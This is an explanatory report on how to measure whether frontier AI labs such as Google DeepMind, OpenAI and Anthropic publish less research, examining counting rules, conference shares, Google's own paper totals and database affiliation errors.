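# Measuring the decline in frontier AI labs' published research

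## What counts as a frontier lab's published research

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models among the most capable of their time. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are the usual examples. These labs have long published research that anyone can read and build on, but many people in the field think they now publish much less of their important work. In June 2017, a team at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to release papers, and quoted one of the lab's researchers as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

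The remark is one anonymous researcher's guess about a hypothetical paper. Testing it against the publication record requires deciding whose papers to count, which subjects and outlets to include, and how to credit a paper whose authors work at more than one institution.

### The transformer paper

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out to improve machine translation. The leading systems of the time were mostly recurrent networks, which work through a sentence one word at a time, so a computer cannot do the steps in parallel. The transformer drops recurrence and relies on attention. For each word the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the word's query with every word's key, divides the results by the square root of the number of entries in a key (d_k), turns them into weights that sum to one, and takes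 the weighted average of the values. Stacked into tables Q, K and V for a whole sentence, the operation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The rest of the paper is just as open. It gives the number of layers, the training data (about 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and 36 million English–French ones), the hardware (one machine with eight Nvidia chips), the training time (12 hours for the base model, three and a half days for the big one) and the formula for the learning rate. Rivals were able to rebuild the model from the text. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) found that the ten largest publicly documented language models drew on Google's innovations, including the transformer, more often than on any other company's.

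Google seems to have earned little directly from the transformer paper. In a July 2026 *Science* article by Celina Zhao, mostly reprinted on the blog Roughly Daily, the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla treats the paper as a cautionary example. Google patented aspects of the transformer, but Abdalla doubts that anyone pays to use them.

This makes the transformer the standard example in arguments about openness, but it is an unusual one. Google published a great many papers in those years, and probably very few were as useful to competitors. A lab could withhold every future paper that useful, and its total paper count would barely change.

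### Core research, preprints and model reports

We therefore need a narrower term, core AI research, which means work on how to build more capable general models: architecture, training methods, data, scaling and efficiency. The list of techniques compiled by Cottier and colleagues gives a fair idea of what this covers. From a survey of large language models, they selected techniques used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk text, and in later steps such as instruction tuning, which teaches it to follow requests. They traced each technique to the earliest paper that introduced it. They then used the developers' own papers to record which techniques went into each of the ten models, which is possible only while developers describe their models.

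Much good research at these labs is not core. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, applies AI to biology. Critics of the labs do not always distinguish such work from core research. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, said it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing projects as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. She may be right, but her prediction differs from the DeepMind researcher's, and a count of biology papers would test only hers.

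Whether a paper counts can depend on its outlet as well as its subject. A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the arXiv server, before or without peer review. Cottier and colleagues included preprints in their count, but a study of conference proceedings leaves out any that never reached a conference. The transformer paper was both a preprint and a conference paper, so a careless researcher could count it twice.

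A model report is the document a developer issues with a new model, whether the developer calls it a technical report, a system card or a model card. It may run to hundreds of pages and still omit how the developer trained the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, but the developer may have described the training fully or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) makes the same distinction, calling a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it discloses a good deal about its practices. The article presents the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a recurring Stanford-led study that scores model developers out of 100 on what they disclose.

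### Crediting a paper to a company

One of the two common rules, the any-author count, credits a company with every paper on which at least one author lists it as an affiliation. Cottier and colleagues used this rule, and when two companies shared a paper, they credited both with all its citations. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to industry as a whole. It used a language model to sort 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences into those with only academic authors and those with at least one industry author. The study dropped a third category, papers with no academic author, because its hand-labelled set of 400 papers contained only 11 of them, too few to check the model's sorting.

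A stricter method, the lead-author count, credits a company only when its researcher is first or last author, on the theory that the first author usually did most of the work and the last one directed it. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford, and his team used this rule in a July 2026 preprint, which was the subject of Zhao's article. They searched for papers from 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) and found 2,077 that qualified, including 688 preprints. The sample excludes Google and Meta because they are publicly traded.

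The transformer paper, one of Google's most influential, shows how much a lab's credit can depend on the counting rule. Six of its eight authors give an address at Google, one gives the University of Toronto, and the last listed gives only a personal email address, though according to footnotes these two also did the work at Google. An any-author count credits both Google and Toronto, while a lead-author count credits Google because the first author listed is a Google researcher. But according to another footnote, all eight contributed equally and are listed in random order. There was a 1 in 28 chance that the two without a Google address would be listed first and last, in which case a lead-author count based on addresses would have given Google no credit.

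Such accidents largely cancel out over thousands of papers, but the difference in what the rules measure remains. If a lab stops publishing its own core research while its staff keep helping university colleagues with theirs, the any-author count may hold steady or even rise, and only the lead-author count will show the change. But the lead-author count can also understate a lab's contribution, because it leaves out papers where the lab's staff supplied the decisive idea but appear in the middle of a long author list.

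Publication counts also depend on how a company is defined. Cottier and colleagues treated DeepMind separately from the rest of Google because it had long operated with some independence. But Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023, so a series that follows either name through that year will show a break unrelated to openness. Databases can be incomplete too. The one Cottier and colleagues used returned so few OpenAI papers that they found and labelled 82 more by hand. Some labs are too young for the comparisons people want to make. Anthropic, for example, was founded in 2021, so it has no 2018 output to compare with later years.

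### Number and share

A company's share of papers is the number it published divided by the total number in the same set. Its share falls even as its own number rises whenever the total grows faster, and AI publishing has grown very fast. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. A company with 60 of those papers in 2014 and 240 in 2024 would have quadrupled its number while its share fell from 5% to 2%.

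| Imaginary company | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Its papers | 60 | 240 |
| All papers at the five conferences | 1,206 | 12,026 |
| Its share | 5.0% | 2.0% |

The number of industry papers is easily confused with their percentage of all papers. Coakley and colleagues write at one point that the number has declined since a peak between 2018 and 2021, but they cite a chart that plots percentages. When the total is growing, the number can fall, stay flat or rise while the percentage falls, so the chart alone cannot support their statement.

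The better measure depends on the claim. Share suits a claim about how much weight the companies carry in the field. Number better suits a claim that they release less than they used to, although papers per researcher would also be a reasonable measure. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an estimate by the firm Zeki Data that Google DeepMind's research and engineering staff has grown by about 27% a year since 2022. At that rate, the staff doubles in about three years, so a lab that kept its number of papers constant would halve its papers per staff member over that time.

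### Five explanations for a fall

If the count does fall, at least for core research, the proposed explanations will be hard to separate, partly because they are of different kinds.

**Tighter internal review.** Internal review is the clearance a company requires before its staff may publish. A company can tighten it by asking more people to approve each paper, applying stricter criteria, or imposing an embargo, which delays finished papers for a fixed period. DeepMind reportedly imposed a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers in 2025. An embargo alone should not cause a lasting fall in publications. If a lab finishes papers at a steady rate and holds each for six months, it loses half a year's worth of publications once, and then its annual count returns to the old level.

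**Strategic secrecy** means withholding a result because rivals could use it. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, says in Zhao's article that a drug company can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies have learned that they often gain little by disclosing a technical advance. The concern can extend to other people's publications. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, wanted significant control over what outside testers of their models could release. Strategic secrecy does not include other commercial reasons for withholding a paper, such as protecting a company's reputation. According to the Financial Times's sources, DeepMind was also reluctant to share papers that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others,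 but a rival could learn little from such a paper about how to build a better model.

A lab that moves its people from open-ended research to products may publish less without withholding anything, because the papers are never written. Nolan describes DeepMind as more tightly organised around improving and selling Gemini than it used to be, and quotes a former DeepMind engineer who said that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

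**Other outlets.** Labs may still publish research in places that a count of papers misses. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, uses the term "blogification" for companies announcing models and releasing code or data through blog posts and technical reports. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) describes a result announced in a tweet. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing open problem. That result is mathematics, not core AI research, but a lab could publish a training method the same way.

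A lab may withhold a result for safety reasons, because it could help someone do harm or speed up the development of models that nobody can yet control. OpenAI cited both safety and competition when it left technical details out of its GPT-4 report in 2023. But Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in Zhao's article that AI research risks speeding up the development of dangerous models whether or not companies publish it.

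Review is a procedure, while secrecy and safety are motives for using it. When DeepMind holds a paper for six months to keep competitors from benefiting from it, which is how Nolan describes the policy's purpose, the delay is both tighter review and strategic secrecy. Proof that a lab has tightened its review therefore doesn't show why, since the same committee could stop one paper for its commercial value and another for its risks. Product focus also overlaps with secrecy. A researcher who moves to the Gemini team has less time to write papers, and any discoveries they make are now worth more to a competitor.

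### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

- June 2017: Google researchers post the transformer paper.
- February 2023: Google tells staff to hold off sharing their work, according to a Washington Post report that Slashdot (2023) excerpted.
- March 2023: OpenAI issues its GPT-4 report.
- April 2023: Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain.
- October 2023: researchers publish the first Foundation Model Transparency Index.
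- April 2025: the Financial Times reports DeepMind's new publication rules.
- April 2025: Meta releases Llama 4, for which Stanford HAI notes that it issued no technical report.
- December 2025: the third edition of the index appears.
- July 2026: Ioannidis and his team post their count of papers from AI startups.
- August 2026: Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, says he will give up day-to-day control of the lab, as Nolan reports.
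- October 2026: Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought control over what outside evaluators publish.

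## Industry's share of conference papers, and Google's own totals

AI researchers present much of their best work at a few large annual conferences, which do the job that journals do in other sciences. Reviewers read each submission, and the organisers reject most of them. Three research teams have measured how much of the work at these conferences companies publish or fund, and all three found that industry's share grew in the late 2010s and then shrank. Yet Google reported more papers at the biggest of these conferences in 2025 than in 2018. The conferences have grown so fast that Google's count could rise while industry's share fell.

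### Companies at five conferences

Coakley and colleagues made the largest of the three counts, covering 56,800 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which specialise in machine learning, and from AAAI and IJCAI, which cover AI more broadly. They excluded purely theoretical papers and plotted the percentage of the remaining 52,328 that had at least one industry author in each year from 2014 to 2024. The percentage rose to a peak somewhere between 2018 and 2021 and then declined, although they describe the change over the whole decade as an increase.

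The yearly percentages appear only on a chart, but the accuracy test gives a rough idea of industry's share. To check the language model that read the affiliations (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash), the team labelled 160 random papers by hand. The model identified 97.06% of the papers that had an industry author, and 92.96% of the papers it flagged had one. The only whole numbers that fit these percentages are 68 papers with an industry author, 71 flagged and 66 flagged correctly, so about 42% of the sample had an industry author. With so small a sample, the true figure for the decade could be anywhere from about 35% to 50%.

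Most of these papers probably have nothing to do with frontier labs, because "industry" here means any company. One paper in the hand-labelled sample came from the Nagoya Institute of Technology and CyberAgent, a Japanese internet company, and it counts as much as a paper from DeepMind. The overall percentage could fall because companies like CyberAgent published fewer conference papers while the frontier labs carried on as before, or because the frontier labs published fewer while the other companies carried on.

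The number of industry papers may well have kept rising. The five conferences accepted 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024. Industry's share would have had to fall by about 45% for its number of papers to drop, and Coakley and colleagues do not report a fall that large.

The pooled percentage also depends on the mix of conferences. AAAI and IJCAI supplied 34% of the papers in 2021 and 26% in 2024. Companies have probably been more active at the three machine-learning conferences. If so, industry's share declined even though this shift pushed it up.

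If the share peaked by 2021, the decline had begun by 2022, and researchers submitted that year's papers in 2021 and the first half of 2022. Google's reported instruction to hold off sharing work and OpenAI's GPT-4 report both came in early 2023, so they can't have started the decline, though they may have prolonged it.

### What industry papers disclose

Coakley and colleagues were mainly interested in reproducibility, meaning whether another team could reach the same conclusions from what a paper provides. They used the model to check each paper for seven things: code, a public dataset, an explanation of how the data was split for training and testing, pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm), the hardware, the software versions and the experimental settings. Overall, the share of empirical papers offering both code and public data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024.

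The team then compared industry papers with purely academic ones on each item, for each conference and year. Industry papers did better in 200 of the 378 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie. Chance could easily produce a gap that small. But academic papers led from 2014 to 2017, and industry papers have led since 2018.

This reversed earlier findings. In *Standing on the Feet of Giants*, Gundersen found academic papers ahead on 15 of 16 items, though the difference was statistically significant for only three. Gundersen also co-wrote the newer study, which repeated the comparison on papers from AAAI and IJCAI in 2014 and 2016. Academic papers were again ahead on six of the seven items, mostly by small margins, such as 10.9% against 9.9% for code.

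Industry's lead since 2018 is also small, and it doesn't seem to extend to code. In the study's supplementary results, industry papers were ahead in 18 of 35 comparisons in 2018 and 19 of 35 in 2022. In both years, academic papers offered code more often at all five conferences. Industry papers did better mainly at reporting how they split their data, which public datasets they used and what hardware they ran. Those details are useful, but code would usually be more useful to a competitor.

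Coakley and colleagues suggest that the change in quality and the fall in industry's share may be connected. With fewer companies taking part, the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research, written by company employees with academic habits. Or companies may release code and data only when these no longer give them an edge, or when releasing them helps their reputation. The researchers add that as AI has become more profitable, companies may have grown more reluctant to publish the work closest to products.

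The study didn't test any of these guesses. But suppose a lab stops publishing the most valuable third of its papers and keeps publishing the rest, with code. Its average published paper becomes more open, while the lab itself becomes more secretive. A study of published papers would detect only the increase in openness.

But industry papers took the lead in 2018, when industry's share was still at or near its peak, so a later decline can't explain how the lead began. It might help explain why the lead lasted.

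The seven items are also fairly crude measures. A paper passes the code test if it mentions a link to code, even if the link is broken or the code is incomplete. It passes the data test if it uses at least one public dataset. One example in the study is a 2022 paper on how large language models memorise their training data. It passed because most of its experiments used a public benchmark, although some used a dataset that its authors could not release. Much frontier research would pass in the same way, because a lab can train a model on private data and test it on public benchmarks.

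### Funding and collaboration

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) measured industry's involvement by funding rather than authorship. It covered 49,811 papers from ten conferences, the latest from 2022, and used funding data from Scopus, a publication database that collects this data mainly from papers' acknowledgements. A paper counted as industry-funded if its listed funders included one that was neither public nor non-profit. Such papers made up 4% of the total in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022.

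These percentages are far lower than the share of papers with a company author, mostly because they count papers that acknowledge company funding. A university paper that thanks Google for a grant counts, even if nobody at Google worked on it. Many of Google's own papers probably don't count, because its employees have little reason to thank it for money. "Big Tech" is also a loose description, since the list of funders has 216 companies. And the version of Scopus that the team used did not include NeurIPS, where Google reports its largest totals.

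Gnewuch and Ruas think that companies have been turning away from conferences towards cheaper and faster outlets. They mention Meta's Llama, whose technical report appeared only as a preprint, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI announced on its own website. They also suggest that the pandemic got researchers used to preprints and that companies were cutting costs. This may all be right, but their two examples do little to explain the decline, which began after 2020, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the Llama report in 2023.

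The same study found that industry-funded papers became more influential as their share fell. By 2021, papers at the top conferences were citing them more often than expected from their number. From 2018 to 2022, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no funding.

The study's headline comparison is less convincing. It reports that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other funding. To get these percentages, the team divided each group's h-index by its number of papers. (A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each.) An h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation favours the smaller group, which was industry, with about a fifth as many papers. The medians don't have this bias, and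 industry is still well ahead on them.

Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, counted papers at two conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2010 to 2023 that had both a company author and an academic one. Because publication databases often miss conference papers or leave out affiliations, they extracted the affiliations from the PDFs. Software matched most of the institutions to an international register, and three automatic methods sorted the rest. People checked by hand where those methods disagreed, which took about 35 hours. Of 20,549 papers, 1,919 (9.3%) were collaborations. The percentage was flat until 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021, and then fell.

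Yamauchi and Katsurai may have missed some papers with both industry and academic authors. Coakley and colleagues refined the instructions for their language model using 400 hand-labelled papers published at the same two conferences between 2013 and 2016. Of those, 58 (14.5%) had both kinds of author. Yamauchi and Katsurai's average for all 14 years is well below that, even though it includes the peak.

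Still, conference growth can't explain their result. The two conferences stopped growing for a while after 2021. By Coakley and colleagues' count, the conferences accepted a combined 2,240 papers in 2021, 1,997 in 2022 and 2,217 in 2023. Because the percentage of collaborations fell while the total stayed below its 2021 level, companies took part in fewer joint papers at these conferences.

Microsoft Research Asia took part in 612 of the collaborations, Alibaba in 544 and the rest of Microsoft Research in 407. Meta had 98 and Google 57, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't make the top ten. So the companies involved were mostly not the ones people have in mind when they complain about secrecy. Google could have stopped sending joint papers to AAAI and IJCAI and barely changed the trend. Some companies may also have moved their papers to NeurIPS or ICLR, which this study doesn't cover.

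Academics led most of the collaborations, judging by the first author. That gives some support to Coakley and colleagues' suggestion that many industry papers are really academic research. It also means that counting every paper with at least one company author credits companies with many papers whose first author is an academic.

The three studies agree that industry's presence peaked within a couple of years of 2020. Their estimates of its size differ widely because they use different measures, namely company authorship, company grants and joint papers. Their agreement on the timing is weaker evidence than it seems because they cover some of the same conferences. All three include AAAI and IJCAI, and two include ICML and ICLR. None separates the frontier labs from other companies.

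### Google's own count

Google is a fairly easy frontier lab to track because it posts a page for each big conference listing its papers there. Google's share of a conference is the number of papers it lists divided by the total number the conference accepted.

| Conference | Google's papers | Covers DeepMind? | All papers | Google's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | nearly 100 | unclear | 1,009 | 9.9% |
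| NeurIPS 2019 | over 120 | unclear | 1,428 | 8.4% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | over 170 | unclear | 3,218 | 5.3% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | over 120 | no, Google Research only | 4,035 | 3.0% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | over 175 | yes | about 5,290 | 3.3% |
| ICML 2023 | over 120 | unclear | 1,828 | 6.6% |
| ICML 2026 | over 130 | yes | over 6,500 | 2.0% |

The conference totals up to 2024 come from Coakley and colleagues. IntuitionLabs' *NeurIPS 2025* reports that the conference accepted 24.5% of about 21,575 submissions, which works out to roughly 5,290 papers. The ICML 2026 total is from Paper Digest's *ICML 2026 Papers & Highlights* (2026). Google's totals are round numbers, so the shares are approximate.

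Between 2018 and 2025, the number of Google papers at NeurIPS rose by about three quarters. The conference grew more than fivefold, so Google's share fell by two thirds, from 9.9% to 3.3%. To keep its 2018 share, Google would have needed about 520 papers in 2025, three times as many as it had. At ICML, Google's paper count rose slightly between 2023 and 2026 while its share fell by about 70%. Reporting only the shares would make it look as if Google had largely stopped publishing, while reporting only the counts would hide its decline relative to the rest of each conference.

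Both conclusions depend on whom Google counted, which changed from year to year. Petrov (2018), in *Google at NeurIPS 2018*, wrote that "Googlers" had co-authored nearly 100 papers, without saying whether this included DeepMind, which Google owned but ran separately. Google (2023) gave a total of more than 170 but sent readers to DeepMind's blog for that lab's conference work, so some or all of DeepMind's papers may be missing from the total. Google (2024) reported only on Google Research, and Google (2025) reported on Google Research, Google DeepMind "and more".

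A change in which groups Google counted almost certainly explains the dip in 2024. Google's total fell by about 50 papers when it reported on Google Research alone and rose by about 55 when it added DeepMind the next year. Google Research was also smaller by then, because Google had merged its Brain team into DeepMind in 2023. A reader who compared the 2023 and 2024 pages without noticing the change could easily mistake the dip for the start of a clampdown on publishing.

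The same problem affects the longer comparison. If Petrov left DeepMind out of the 2018 count, some of the later increase comes from including it. If DeepMind had about 75 papers of its own at NeurIPS 2018, Google's total would have been about the same in both years, and its share would have fallen from about 17% to 3.3%. The fall in share is therefore well supported, and could be steeper than the table shows, but the rise in the number of papers is less certain.

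A smaller mismatch in the totals is that Coakley and colleagues left out the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, while Google's lists appear to include papers from it, such as the one on Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets. This makes Google's share in 2023 and 2024 look slightly higher than it was.

Google's lists also include any paper with at least one Google author, so the totals could hold steady while the company's own core research disappeared from the lists. They include papers by people who have since left Google, and a paper on auctions counts as much as one on training language models.

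### Who filled the conferences

Much of the growth came from China. Praas, Spanz and colleagues analysed the affiliations on every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 for the data project AI World. They concluded in *From Beijing to San Francisco* (2025) that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape the field. According to a Stanford report cited in the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026), China has also passed the US in AI papers, citations and patents, though the US still leads in frontier models and private investment.

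Press accounts of the AI World data disagree about whether Google or Tsinghua University in Beijing had the most papers at NeurIPS 2025. The reason isn't clear. Some accounts may have counted Google Research and Google DeepMind as one institution and others as two, or they may have credited shared papers differently.

The South China Morning Post describes a different ranking, which went viral in May 2026. Lopushanskyy, who compiled it, made one count that credited every author's institution and another that credited only the first author's. Tsinghua came first in both, with 174 papers in the first-author count.

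That is about as many first-author papers at one conference as Google's total number of papers at NeurIPS 2025. Universities have a much larger presence in this field than they used to, so Google's falling share is weak evidence of secrecy.

### A drop at ICLR

The number of papers is better evidence, and it fell at one conference, ICLR. Google reported over 125 papers at ICLR 2025. For ICLR 2026, Google (2026) reported over 95, including DeepMind's, which is about a quarter fewer. ICLR accepted over 5,300 papers in 2026, so Google's share was about 1.8%.

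The drop at ICLR 2026 fits the timing of the April 2025 reports that DeepMind had tightened its rules, but the rules had no obvious effect on the conferences before and after it, which would be odd if they caused the drop. Researchers submitted their ICLR papers in autumn 2025. They had submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers in May, also after the reports, and Google's total there was the highest in the table. Google (2026) then reported over 130 papers at ICML, where submissions were made in January. Totals for a single conference also vary because a team that misses one deadline can send its paper to the next conference a few months later.

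Google's NeurIPS total has grown little, from over 170 papers in 2023 to over 175 in 2025, which may be a more worrying sign. Zeki Data estimates that DeepMind's research and engineering staff grew by about 27% a year over that period. If Google's other research groups grew as fast, and if the two totals cover the same groups, the company published over a third fewer NeurIPS papers per researcher in 2025 than in 2023. Neither assumption is safe, particularly the second, because the 2023 total may leave out much of DeepMind. Counts from a company's whole publication list at least don't depend on which conference its researchers chose.

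## Publication lists of individual companies

To count all of a company's publications, researchers usually start from a bibliographic database, which records each paper's title, authors, date and citations, along with the authors' institutions. Two of the main sources on AI companies use OpenAlex, a free database. Cottier and colleagues used it to compare 23 companies from 2010 to mid-2023, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses it to count AI publications worldwide. OpenAlex covers journals, conferences and preprints, but it contains many errors in authors' affiliations, some of which make a company appear to publish less than it does.

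### How to build a company's list

To choose companies, Cottier and colleagues scored each candidate on its citations among the 100,000 most-cited AI papers and on the number of notable AI systems it had produced, then kept the 25 with the highest sum of the two scores. They later dropped two that owed their place to a single outlier. OpenAI was too small to qualify on citations alone, and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, publicised too few of its systems to qualify on systems alone. This method would miss a company that disclosed neither its papers nor its systems.

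The team then searched OpenAlex for every work since January 2010 that had at least one author at one of these companies and carried the tag "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". The tags seem to work well, since the dataset included 125 of the 128 papers from these companies that the team knew to be about machine learning. However, these were mostly prominent papers, which databases tend to handle best.

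OpenAlex treats "Microsoft (United States)" and "Microsoft Research (United Kingdom)" as different institutions, so the team merged such entries. It also found that 14% of the works were duplicates, often because the same paper had come out in two places, and kept only the most-cited copy of each. That left 66,175 papers.

Failing to remove duplicates can falsely suggest a decline. Suppose a lab posts every paper as a preprint and then presents it at a conference, and a database counts both versions. If the lab stops presenting at conferences, its count halves, even though it releases as much research as before.

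### Wrong and missing affiliations

The worst errors concerned OpenAI. OpenAlex had labeled only 81 works as OpenAI's, but Cottier and colleagues found 236 in which an author's printed affiliation contained "OpenAI" or "Open AI". For DeepMind, the figures were 801 and 1,182. The labels therefore covered about a third of OpenAI's work and two thirds of DeepMind's. The GPT-3 paper, one of OpenAI's most influential, was among those without a label. If OpenAlex had corrected its labels only for new papers, OpenAI's output could have appeared to triple even if it had not changed.

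To repair the list, the team took titles from OpenAI's own research page and matched them to records in OpenAlex. This added 82 papers and brought OpenAI's total to 163, still the lowest of the 23 companies. OpenAI's total citations rose from about 13,000 to 20,000, but its citations per author per year fell from 163 to 96 because the average number of authors per year nearly doubled. On average, the added papers drew roughly half as many citations as those already on the list.

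Other errors credit a company with papers it didn't produce. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, came from the University of Toronto. A journal republished the paper in 2017, when one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, was at OpenAI. OpenAlex credited this version to OpenAI and wrongly listed Geoffrey Hinton at OpenAI and Sutskever at Google. The republished paper had 18,199 citations, enough to distort any comparison involving OpenAI, so the team removed it by hand.

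Other mistakes are easier to fix once somebody notices them. For example, OpenAlex had filed SenseTime's papers under "Group Sense", so the team renamed the entry.

When a paper gives no institution, the database may infer one from the author's other recent papers, as Stanford HAI explains. This is risky because AI researchers change employers so often. If a researcher moves from Google to OpenAI and their first paper there lists no affiliation, the database could easily credit it to Google.

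It is hard to say how common these errors are. Cottier and colleagues searched the original addresses for each company's name and found no match for an average of 9% of works, with Uber the highest at 22%. But most of the unmatched addresses were blank, and the three blank ones the team checked by hand had the right label, so the true error rate is probably lower. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) uses OpenAlex's author and institution data for 138,000 computer-science preprints, but cautions against relying too heavily on the author data.

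### Interns, professors and company signatures

Even a database without errors would need a rule for counting interns' papers. PhD students often spend a few months at a lab and publish the work after they return to their university. Some list the company, some the university and some both. For example, a database that assigns authors by listed affiliation would place the transformer paper's Toronto author outside Google. If a lab changed its advice to interns about which affiliation to list, its paper count would change too.

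Joint appointments can distort a count of a company's papers. Some senior academics also work part-time for an AI company, as Hinton did for a decade at Google while keeping a post at the University of Toronto. Professors who run a research group are usually listed last on its papers. If such a professor lists both employers, a lead-author count that includes last authors credits the company with most of what the university group publishes, including papers that no full-time employee worked on. The lead-author rule is meant to be stricter than the any-author rule, but here it may be no better. When the appointment ends, the company's count drops suddenly, and an outsider might think the company had become more secretive.

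Some papers have no individual author. The GPT-4 report names OpenAI as its author and lists the contributors inside. Anyone counting papers by lead author has to decide how to treat such a document. Stanford HAI also lists group authorship among the reasons that databases lack affiliations. Labs tend to sign their model reports this way, so the gaps are likely to affect some of their best-known documents.

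Counting a company's papers also involves deciding how to treat mergers. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's work as Google's when ranking the organisations that build notable models, and only a combined total can be compared reliably before and after DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain. A search for "DeepMind" alone would show a sudden increase in papers because Brain's researchers began publishing under the new name.

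### Why the newest years look low

Databases take time to record new papers, so the count for the latest year tends to be low and to rise when someone repeats the search a year later. OpenAlex had a more serious problem because much of its data came from Microsoft Academic Graph, an older catalogue that Microsoft stopped updating in May 2021. Cottier and colleagues found that OpenAlex held less data for 2022, and to some extent for 2021, as a result.

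A graph of annual counts from the same data would have shown company research falling from 2021, about when the conference studies found industry's share past its peak. The match would have been a coincidence rather than confirmation, since those studies took their data from Scopus or from the papers themselves.

To treat old and new papers alike, the team counted citations only in a paper's year of publication and the three years after it. Data collection stopped in June 2023, before that period had ended for papers from 2020 onwards, so a chart of citations by publication year would also have fallen at the end.

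Stanford HAI reports that conferences' share of AI publications fell from 36.6% in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, but warns that many papers appear as preprints first and that the database may not yet have recorded where they were later published. The publication figures in the 2026 report stop at 2024, so they can't show any effect of the rules that DeepMind reportedly tightened in 2025.

### The companies compared, 2010 to 2023

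The yearly data were so uneven that the totals are more useful than any trend. The table gives the totals for six of the companies, with the average number of citations per paper in the first few years after publication.

| Company | AI papers, 2010 to mid-2023 | Average citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 |
| Google, without DeepMind | 10,094 | 43 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 |
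| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 |
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 |

Apart from Baidu, the companies rank in nearly opposite orders on these figures from Cottier and colleagues. Microsoft published about 90 times as many papers as OpenAI, but OpenAI's average paper drew more than five times as many citations. Annual citations per author follow a similar pattern, with OpenAI at 96, DeepMind at 47, SenseTime at 37 and Microsoft at 26. Meta also did well on this measure, and most of the Chinese companies did badly, although Huawei and Tencent ranked fourth and sixth by number of papers.

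If anything, OpenAlex understated the small labs' lead. Semantic Scholar, another database, recorded on average 1.9 times as many citations as OpenAlex for papers the team found in both, but 4.2 times as many for OpenAI's papers and 3.6 times as many for DeepMind's.

The team also split the data into 2010–2016 and 2017–2023, and most of the rankings held, though IBM published more than Google in the earlier period and less in the later one. These periods are too long to show when a company began to hold papers back, and the second combines the years when the labs were most open with the years when they are supposed to have become less open.

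The comparison is most useful as a baseline for OpenAI. The company was founded in December 2015, so its 163 papers average about 22 a year, against roughly 750 a year for Google. OpenAI has never published many papers, even when it had a reputation for openness, and its influence came from a small number of them.

The larger companies' influence also seems to have been concentrated in a few papers. The study's list of important techniques includes 26 that came at least partly from industry and were used by at least one of ten large language models. Google originated 14 of them, OpenAI five and Meta three. Even if each technique came from a different paper, they would account for only 26 of more than 66,000 papers. A rise or fall in a company's total number of papers is therefore poor evidence about its core research.

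No later study seems to have repeated the comparison year by year for OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. Anthropic was too new to be in the original study. Repeating the analysis of techniques would also be harder now. The team already had to leave out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 because too little was public about how they were built.

### Startups worth over $1 billion

The startup study by Ioannidis and his team includes both Anthropic and OpenAI. Of its 2,077 papers, 1,389 had passed peer review and the rest were preprints. More than half of the 317 companies had no qualifying papers, so the others must have averaged at least 13 each. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations. Megvii, a Chinese computer-vision company, came second and Anthropic seventh.

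These results show that the companies publish little, but they don't establish that publishing has declined. Many of the startups didn't exist in 2018, so they had no earlier output to compare against. Others build products on other companies' models and may never have done research worth publishing. A valuation above $1 billion shows that investors expect a company to make money, but it is little evidence of whether the company has a research lab.

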